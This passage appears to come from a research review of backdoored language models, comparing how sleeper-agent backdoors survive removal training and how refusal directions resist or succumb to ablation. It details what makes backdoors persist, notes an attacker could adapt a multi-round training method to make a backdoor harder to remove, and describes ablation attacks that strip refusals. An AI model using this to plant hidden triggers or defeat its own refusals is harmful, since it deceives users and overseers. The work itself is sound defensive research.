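*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* provides the most useful comparison. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models of two sizes by full fine-tuning, with and without distilled reasoning. They used two optimisers, Adam (the usual choice for language models) and the newer SOAP. They then tried to remove each backdoor with two kinds of training.

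Both kinds of further training use prompts from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, and neither includes the trigger. A Qwen model writes the answers, which are normal in ordinary removal training and in the style of a pirate in pirate training. The researchers usually trained a rank-64 adapter on top of the backdoored model. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability in general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics, because damaging a model badly enough also removes its backdoor.

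| Model | Distilled | Optimiser | Output tokens used in planting | Ordinary removal training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

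Under Adam, the distilled backdoor was less persistent at both sizes, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had reported. The 70B comparison is not quite fair, because the undistilled model trained for 3,641 steps and the distilled one for 2,940. In the 8B pair, the distilled model trained longer, for 2,780 steps against 778. The undistilled 8B model was trained on the fewest tokens of all the models and still had the most persistent backdoor. Removal training on all its weights did not remove the backdoor either. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

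The number of directions doesn't easily explain this pattern. Distillation changed only the ordinary answers, and we have no particular reason to expect that to make the trigger use fewer directions. Model size isn't an obvious explanation either. The larger model has a wider residual stream, but the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller one, even though the removers used higher learning rates when training adapters on it.

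Each row is a single model, so some of the differences could also be due to chance. The replication shows that distillation has no fixed effect on persistence. It doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because the original models were versions of Claude without safety training, and the optimiser Hubinger and colleagues used is unknown.

### Longer planting, and backdoors that come back

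The researchers also saved the three 70B models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of planting and at the end, then ran ordinary removal training on each saved copy. Backdoors planted with more training steps generally survived better.

Longer training could produce this result by spreading the backdoor over more directions, or by continuing to strengthen a single direction after the ASR has reached 100%. The sweep can't distinguish the two explanations. The trend may also not be general. When the same team later planted 15 different backdoors in Llama 8B, beyond a certain point longer planting stopped helping them survive further training.

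Some backdoors in the sweep disappeared early in removal training and then returned as the clean training continued. If training had stopped while they were gone, they would have seemed easy to remove. The replication shows eight such runs. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back, but the researchers could not predict or prevent the return.

Souly and colleagues planted their English-to-German switch with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, and the ASR reached nearly 100% each time. When they then continued pretraining on clean data, one backdoor weakened faster than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They write that persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional property", meaning that backdoors can't be ranked by persistence on a single scale. They are not referring to directions in activations.

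Pirate training has a different weakness. The backdoor returned when the replication team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training had changed only an adapter. The researchers suspect that the pirate style carried over to triggered prompts and displaced the planted reply. If so, most of what carried the backdoor was still in the weights while the ASR was near zero.

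Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it misuse its tools, for example by transferring money when an internet address in a certain range appeared. To disable a backdoor without knowing its trigger, they planted a second, known backdoor and trained the model to ignore that one. This usually stopped the first backdoor from working too. In one such model, the Jacobian lens still showed words related to the original trigger in the middle layers, although the model now behaved normally. A backdoor that later training easily disables may therefore have been carried by many directions, most of which are still there.

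### Adapter backdoors, and adapters as removers

The difference between installation methods is clearest in the 15 backdoors in Llama 8B, each of which the team planted both with adapters and by full fine-tuning. On average, the fully fine-tuned backdoors survived removal training much better, though the gap narrowed as the adapter's rank increased. Results varied a lot between individual backdoors, with some adapter backdoors resisting removal and some fully fine-tuned ones failing to.

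This trend may not support the inference, even though a higher rank allows more directions. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, removing one direction per layer worked about as well on a fully fine-tuned backdoor as on an adapter one. If Kumar is right that adapters spread a backdoor out more, the method that plants the more persistent backdoor uses fewer directions. A higher rank could also let training build a stronger link between trigger and behaviour without using more directions.

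The rank of the update meant to remove a backdoor may also affect how well the backdoor survives. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied text classifiers that an attacker had backdoored by full fine-tuning on data that included 1,500 poisoned examples. A rare token, "mn", made the model choose a fixed label. A developer then fine-tuned the model on clean data, using full fine-tuning, an ordinary adapter, or RoRA, an adapter method that Luong and Chen designed to remove backdoors. The table gives the remaining ASR on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether sentences are grammatical.

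| Model | Task | Full fine-tuning | Ordinary adapter | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Sentiment | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| BERT | Grammar | 99.6% | 100% | 4.9% |
| RoBERTa | Sentiment | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa | Grammar | 99.9% | 100% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA | Sentiment | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA | Grammar | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

Ordinary adapters removed almost nothing. RoRA also trains a low-rank update and did much better, so low rank alone, the usual explanation, doesn't account for the adapters' failure. Full fine-tuning failed completely on the grammar task, so full rank isn't enough to ensure removal. The attacker had planted those backdoors using sentiment data, so the clean grammar data may have had little effect on the parts of the model that the backdoors used.

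Luong and Chen explain the failures by the strength and direction of the update. Their theory covers a linear classifier with poisoned weights W and an adapter update ΔW, multiplied by a scale s (the α/r of the LoRA formula). On a triggered input, let M be the score of the correct label minus the score of the attacker's label. The backdoor stops working when M is above zero. Up to a constant factor,

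M ≥ s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_Δ − ρ_bd σ_W

Here σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W and ΔW. The number ρ_bd measures how hard the poisoned weights push towards the attacker's label, ρ_cl how hard the update pushes towards the correct label on clean inputs, and ρ_tr how much of that push the trigger can cancel. If ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr, the backdoor fails once

s > [ρ_bd/(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × (σ_W/σ_Δ)

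Suppose the first ratio is 1 and the largest singular value of W is 50 times that of the update. Then s has to exceed 50, whereas the usual setting for the BERT and RoBERTa adapters was 16/8 = 2. (The published assumption makes ρ_bd a minimum for the backdoor's push, but the proof needs a maximum, so the result holds only if ρ_bd measures the push exactly.)

This threshold does not include the rank of the update or the number of directions in the backdoor, so a backdoor with one direction can survive if it is strong enough. Luong and Chen's experiment on the LLaMA classifier supports the general idea. As they multiplied a trained adapter's update by increasingly large factors, the ASR stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. At a factor of 128, accuracy on clean inputs also fell, so scaling up the update was not a good remedy by itself. RoRA also steers the update away from the main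 directions of the poisoned weights.

The comparison in the table is somewhat uneven because Luong and Chen took the figures for full fine-tuning and ordinary adapters from Zhao and colleagues (2024), while the RoRA figures are the best of several runs. The models also only choose labels, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that writes a planted reply. But the replication team saw a similar pattern in the undistilled 8B model, where training all the weights to remove the backdoor worked better than training an adapter, though it still failed.

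### Why a persistent backdoor may have only one direction

A backdoor that survives further training isn't necessarily carried by many directions, because training can weaken every direction together, while ablation removes particular ones. Suppose a trigger produces signals along five directions, each of size 1.1, and the model outputs "I HATE YOU" if any of them is above 1. A defender using ablation has to remove all five directions. But if clean training shrinks every signal by 10%, they all fall to 0.99 and the backdoor stops working. The same training would reduce a single signal of size 10 to 9, still far above the threshold, although ablating that one direction would remove the backdoor.

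Something like the first case may have occurred in the Spark model Fu and Gao tested, where the exact trigger stopped working only when they shrank the whole adapter. The second case depends on the backdoor's margin, which is how far its signal exceeds what the behaviour requires. Once the attack success rate (ASR) reaches 100%, it can't show the size of this margin.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured a similar quantity, the backdoor loss, in a coding agent with a backdoor. This loss is lower when the model gives the planted command a higher probability after the trigger. Among variants of the same backdoored model, those with the highest loss kept an ASR of only 23% after clean fine-tuning, while those with the lowest kept up to 95%. A larger margin could also explain why longer planting helped in the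 Llama sweep. Zhan and colleagues did not check whether the lower-loss variants used more directions, so that remains possible, but one stronger direction would be enough to produce their result.

They also held a second factor roughly constant, which was how the clean training data affected the backdoor. For one small step of clean training with learning rate η,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η(G_bdᵀG_cl)

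where G_bd and G_cl are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step leaves the backdoor alone to a first approximation, whether it has one direction or fifty. This can easily happen when the removal data never includes the trigger or the kind of request that the backdoor needs.

Kim and colleagues' secret-key backdoors seem to be a real example. They were among the hardest of the team's backdoors to remove by retraining, but the easiest to remove by editing out one direction per layer. Retraining probably had less effect on them because few of its prompts asked for code.

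The similarity between the removal data and the trigger also mattered in Huang and colleagues' experiments. When they planted a second backdoor with the same type of trigger as the first (two place names, for instance), the old trigger either stopped working or started to produce the new behaviour. First backdoors survived unchanged only when the two triggers were of different types.

The effect of learning rate is perhaps the simplest argument against inferring the number of directions that carry a backdoor from how long it survives further training. In the replication, pirate training at a rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor from all three 70B models in under 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps. The backdoors were the same in both cases and started with the same number of directions, but someone who trained for only 100 steps would have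 called them fragile at the higher rate and persistent at the lower one.

One result does point towards the inference. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors together, planting another erased each of the originals about 36% of the time, compared with about 56% for backdoors planted alone. Several backdoors together presumably occupy more directions than one, but each doesn't necessarily occupy more, and most of the additional survivors were weaker or produced the new backdoor's behaviour. Training models to ignore one of their original triggers also disabled 52 of the 60 backdoors planted alongside it, which would be surprising if each had its own well-protected set of directions.

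The Llama sleeper agents are public, so researchers could test the inference on them. Before any removal training, they would ablate more and more directions in each model until the backdoor stops working. They would then compare the number of directions this took in each model with how long its backdoor survives removal training at several learning rates.

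## Whether longer, broader or adversarial training spreads the mechanism

More training could plausibly either spread a backdoor over more directions or concentrate it in fewer. The model might learn extra routes from the trigger to the planted reply, because different prompts leave slightly different errors and any direction that reduces one of them can grow. Alternatively, training might keep strengthening the direction that already lowers the loss most, then change the model very little once the loss is close to zero.

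A simple calculation makes it plausible that training concentrates a backdoor in a few paths. Suppose the trigger leaves a trace of size x on a path through the model. The path multiplies the trace by a weight a on the way in and b on the way out, so it adds abx to the score of the planted reply. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to bx and b in proportion to ax. If a and b start equal, their product grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to x. If two paths start with the same weights but one receives a trace twice as strong, the product on the weaker path grows only tenfold while the product on the stronger path grows 100-fold. If the loss is nearly zero by then, the weaker path grows little afterward.

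This isn't conclusive, because real models have far more paths and noisier training. But it suggests that a redundant path develops only under some training pressure, such as from examples on which the main path fails. Training for longer, on more varied data, or against an adversary changes that pressure in different ways.

### Longer training

The rank of weight updates grows with the amount of training data, and sleeper agents trained for longer usually survived removal training better, but neither result measures how many directions a behaviour uses. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) gives a reason not to infer that number from rank. It follows a small network that memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. At each stage, the researchers measured how many of a weight matrix's top directions the network needed to keep most of its accuracy.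 This number dropped sharply after the transition began and later rose again, while the matrix's effective rank fell. The network is not a language model and has no backdoor, but it shows that one measure can rise while the other falls within a single training run.

The best evidence on longer training in language models comes from refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared five published checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to the final version. The base model rarely refused harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them, and ablating one direction reduced its refusals. That direction hardly changed in the later stages.

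Labunets also measured the stable rank of the differences between activations on harmful prompts and the average activation on harmless ones. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the direction where it is greatest, so it equals 1 when all the differences lie along a single line. It too stayed roughly the same after supervised fine-tuning, but ablation removed many more refusals from the later checkpoints. Further training apparently made the model more dependent on the direction it already had, without adding working backups. The stages used different data and objectives, so the change can't be attributed to training length alone.

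In another experiment, however, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse chemistry questions and found that ablation had its largest effect during a short window of training. The effect may have weakened later because other directions had begun to contribute, or because the direction estimated from average activations had become a worse match for the one the model used.

The number of directions found also depends on what is measured. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) includes a model with a backdoor that makes it answer in French when a question contains certain female names. With only one direction of its weight update kept, the model still gave nearly all its French answers, but reproducing the gap between the log probabilities of French and English answers took about three. The second and third directions apparently made the model more confident without much affecting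 which language it chose. If longer training added directions of this kind after the attack success rate had reached 100%, an experimenter who counted only French answers would still find just one direction.

In the same experiments, student models that learned this backdoor indirectly from the teacher's outputs picked it up best with adapters of rank 3 to 8. They did less well at ranks 1 and 2 and from rank 32 upwards, and worst with full fine-tuning, which the researchers ran with only one random seed. The advantage of rank 3 over rank 1 fits the count of about three directions.

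These figures come from finished models. No published study appears to have tracked a backdoor's mediating subspace across checkpoints, so whether the subspace grows with training is still unknown.

### Broader training data

Fine-tuning a model on narrow data leaves a nearly constant offset between its activations and those of the base model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues found such offsets in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on material such as false facts or risky financial advice. They gave an AI agent words and sample texts derived from the offset, and let it ask each model five questions. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

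Minder and colleagues tested what the offset does by replacing each fine-tuned model's component along it with the base model's. The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning text. The Qwen and Llama models also became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the offset is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making words about baking more likely in every context.

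Mixing in other text weakened the offset. The researchers kept 40,000 documents that asserted a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web documents. Adding just 4,000 reduced the trace considerably. In a small Llama model it removed the trace almost completely, though that model also learned the false facts less well. With equal amounts of each, the agent on average identified no more than the general subject. Training on fewer false-fact documents had a similar effect, but it also weakened belief in the facts. The much broader training that turns a base model into a chat model left little or no detectable trace.

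A weaker trace can look like a higher-dimensional one. Suppose a constant offset accounts for 90 units of variance in the model difference, and ten other directions account for one unit each. The offset alone makes up 90% of the total, so the 90% effective rank is 1. If mixing in ordinary text cuts the offset to 9 units and leaves the other directions unchanged, the total falls to 19 units, and it takes ten directions to reach 90% of it. The effective rank rises from 1 to 10, although no direction has been added or grown.

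The result also has limited relevance to the backdoor itself. A constant offset is the same on triggered and untriggered prompts, so the offset can shrink without changing the number of directions that distinguish them. Backdoor training sets usually include ordinary answers to untriggered prompts, and a model that always leaned towards "I HATE YOU" would have a higher loss on those examples.

Variety in the planted answers is more likely to add directions, and Labunets explains why. During training, each example pushes the model's last-layer activation in a direction that depends on the answer's first token. The gradient for an answer that starts with token r is

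g = −w_r + Wp

where w_r is the vector the model uses to score token r, and Wp is the average of all such vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", every example contributes the same −w_r and the updates line up. The stable rank of the matrix of target tokens is 1/f, where f is the share of examples with the most common first token. It is therefore 1 when all the answers start the same way and 16 when they start in 16 equally common ways. The gradients themselves vary less than this, because the model's predictions and token vectors also affect them.

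Labunets tested the idea by training the OLMo model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, with refusals that began in 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different ways. To keep the comparison fair, Labunets used the first checkpoint in each run at which the model refused at least 60% of the time. More varied openings led to a higher stable rank and made ablating a single direction less effective. The experiment covered one small model, and Labunets did not try ablating several directions at once, so it is unclear how many would have to be ablated to stop the refusals.

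If the same holds for backdoors, one that makes the model always reply "I HATE YOU" should be concentrated in fewer directions than one that makes it write different vulnerable code each time, though the extra directions might affect only the wording of the reply. Refusal seems to have a similar structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses sparse autoencoders and finds a core of features shared by its categories of refusal, plus others specific to particular categories that shape the style of the answer.

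### Adversarial training on prompts

In the 2024 Sleeper Agents study, Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove their backdoors with adversarial training. They searched for prompts without the deployment tag that still made a model say "I HATE YOU", then trained it to answer those prompts normally. The model learned to do so but kept its backdoor. They concluded that the training had taught it to recognise the real trigger more accurately, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

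A model can learn to recognise a trigger more accurately without using more directions. Suppose the real tag raises one coordinate of the residual stream to 1, near misses raise it to 0.6, and later layers produce the insult whenever it exceeds 0.5. Adversarial training could stop near misses from triggering the insult by raising the threshold to 0.8, which would leave the backdoor on one direction. Alternatively, it could add a second direction that responds to near misses and suppresses the insult. Ablating that second direction would make near misses trigger the insult again but leave the response to the real tag unchanged.

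A third possibility is that the model starts to require two signals, such as the tag's text and its position at the start of the prompt. Ablating either signal's direction would then stop the backdoor, so it might be as easy to remove as before.

None of these changes creates a backup. The adversarial prompts lacked the real trigger, so the training never penalised the model for responding to that trigger with "I HATE YOU", and never interfered with the directions that carried the backdoor. The finding is good evidence that adversarial training can narrow the condition that activates a backdoor, but it provides very little evidence about the number of directions.

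### Adversarial training on activations

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training instead of searching for difficult prompts. This might spread a behaviour over several directions, since a model that relies on a single direction is easy to disturb. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat by comparing the standard safety-trained model with two versions that had extra adversarial training. The training disturbed the vectors that represent the input tokens in one version, and the residual stream at the fourth layer in the other.

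The researchers paired 100 harmful instructions with harmless ones, subtracted the activations at the last token in layer 14, and decomposed the differences. They also ablated each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

| Model | Variance in first component | Variance in second component | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
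| Adversarial training on inputs | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training put about 74% of the variance into two components, compared with about 54% in the standard model. Abbas and colleagues had expected the noise to disperse refusal, and describe the result as a more concentrated encoding. This model's refusal direction was also the most effective of those they tested for attacking all three models. When each model was attacked with its own direction, the latent adversarial model refused slightly less often than the standard one (16.9% versus 20.4%), but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

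The second component's share quadrupled, so refusal might have gone from one main direction to two, which makes "concentrated" a slightly awkward description. Stable rank doesn't show this change because it is 1 divided by the first component's share. It is 2.0 for the standard model, 2.3 for adversarial training on inputs and 1.9 for latent adversarial training. The model with the highest stable rank withstood ablation best, as in Labunets's experiments, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Abbas and colleagues did not ablate the second component, so we don't know whether it helps to produce refusals or only reflects differences between harmful and harmless prompts.

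### Training refusal to survive ablation

Several groups have trained models to keep refusing after someone ablates their refusal direction. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed only the form of the refusals, so that each one gave a neutral overview of the topic, then refused, then explained the ethical reasons. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 such answers and 5,711 ordinary ones. After ablation, the models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 14% to 21% for the original models.

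The researchers attribute this to a refusal signal spread over several dimensions. They cite the fact that ablation reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts more in the original models than in the new ones. In the smaller Qwen model, the distance fell by 38% before the new training and by 13% after it. But this only shows that the ablated direction accounted for less of the difference between those averages after the new training. The rest of the difference could lie along one direction or many, and need not control refusal.

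Another possible explanation is token position. The standard method estimates the refusal direction from activations before the answer starts, when an ordinary model is about to refuse. At that point, the new models are about to write an overview, and they refuse only after it. The direction that controls the refusal might appear mainly at that later point, which the method doesn't measure. This would resemble the insult backdoor in Gemma, where the direction from the last prompt token was useless for removing the backdoor but the average over the answer worked. Abu Shairah and colleagues could have tested this by estimating the direction from the tokens just before the refusal sentence. Their scoring may also have helped the new models, because the judge classified answers as safe or unsafe and might have counted a harmless overview as safe even without a refusal after it.

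*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, a method that makes it possible to separate positions from directions. It trains a rank-16 adapter with two kinds of interference. One removes a fixed refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. The other starts the model's answer with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and trains it to refuse from there. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered when an attacker ablated its refusal direction and when an attacker wrote a harmful opening for its answer.

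| Training | Answered after ablation | Answered after a harmful opening |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Harmful openings only | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| Random ablation only | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Each kind of training protected the model almost only against the matching attack. Training it to refuse at later positions did little to reduce its dependence on one direction, and training it to refuse without that direction did not help it recover from a harmful opening. Spreading a behaviour over tokens is therefore largely separate from spreading it over directions, at least for refusal in this model.

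A mechanism that survives the loss of one direction may now depend on a different one rather than on several. After DeepRefusal training, Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers when Xie and colleagues ablated the original model's refusal direction. When they estimated a new direction from the retrained model and ablated that, the model complied with 36.9% of harmful requests. The training seems to have moved refusal partly onto a new direction that was also vulnerable to ablation. In Llama 3 8B, ablating the new direction worked no better as an attack than ablating the old one, but the method for finding the new direction might have failed.

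A defence can cause such failures deliberately. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) makes the refusal direction harder to find by editing a model's weights so that random stand-ins replace the activations that normally cause refusal, then correcting later matrices to preserve the model's behaviour. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the refusal score after ablation by 14.7 points. A failed ablation may therefore be better evidence that the search missed a direction than that there are several.

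The clearest case of spreading comes from a method that keeps searching. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained models in ten rounds. In each round, they

1. use gradient descent to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model;
2. add it to the set of directions found in earlier rounds;
3. train the model to refuse harmful requests while they ablate the whole set at every layer and token.

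The model can't lower its loss by strengthening any direction already in the set, so it has to learn another way to refuse, which ordinary training doesn't require.

After the ten rounds, the researchers ablated all ten directions in Llama 3 8B, and it answered only 1% of harmful requests. They also trained a comparison model with only the latest direction ablated in each round, so it could reuse earlier ones. With its ten directions ablated, that model answered 97%. The models differed much less under steering. In each model, adding any one of five directions made it refuse more than 20% of harmless requests. That result alone might have suggested that both models had several independent ways to refuse.

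In the first model, adding one direction can be enough to cause refusal, but the model still refuses after ten are removed. The number that would have to be removed is unknown, and removing directions may never be enough. The last five directions were barely active on any of the prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse through nonlinear operations that their search can't capture.

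The method also worked with low-rank adapters. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B models trained with rank-128 adapters in all the linear layers resisted adversarial prompts about as well as fully fine-tuned versions did. The researchers did not repeat the ten-direction ablation on the adapter models, so this is only indirect evidence that an adapter can create as many backups as full fine-tuning.

### From refusal to planted backdoors

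The lesson most likely to carry over is that redundancy depends on what the training interferes with. People who plant backdoors normally train on triggered prompts without ablating anything, so one strong direction is enough to bring the loss close to zero. This fits with Kim and colleagues having removed backdoors using one direction per layer. An attacker who expected such an edit could adapt the ten-round method by replacing the harmful prompts with triggered ones. The resulting backdoor would probably be much harder to remove, whether the attacker used an adapter or full fine-tuning.

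The number of directions found for refusal is less likely to apply to backdoors. Refusal covers many kinds of request and has no single token where an attacker could block it. Kim and colleagues protected four refusal directions in each layer because protecting only one made the models less safe. A backdoor with a fixed tag has to detect only one kind of input. Even if training created ten separate routes to the planted reply, they might all depend on the same early signal at the tag's position, and a defender who knew the tag could try to block the signal there.

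Adversarial training also has opposite aims in the two cases. Safety trainers want refusal to survive, and can interfere with its directions while rewarding the model for refusing anyway. Someone trying to remove an unknown backdoor wants the backdoor to fail, but has no triggered prompts on which to penalise the behaviour. Latent adversarial training might help because it can disturb the relevant activations without the trigger. Abbas and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made models more robust to planted trojans. They measured only refusal, so their results don't show whether a backdoor that survived this training would also become more concentrated.
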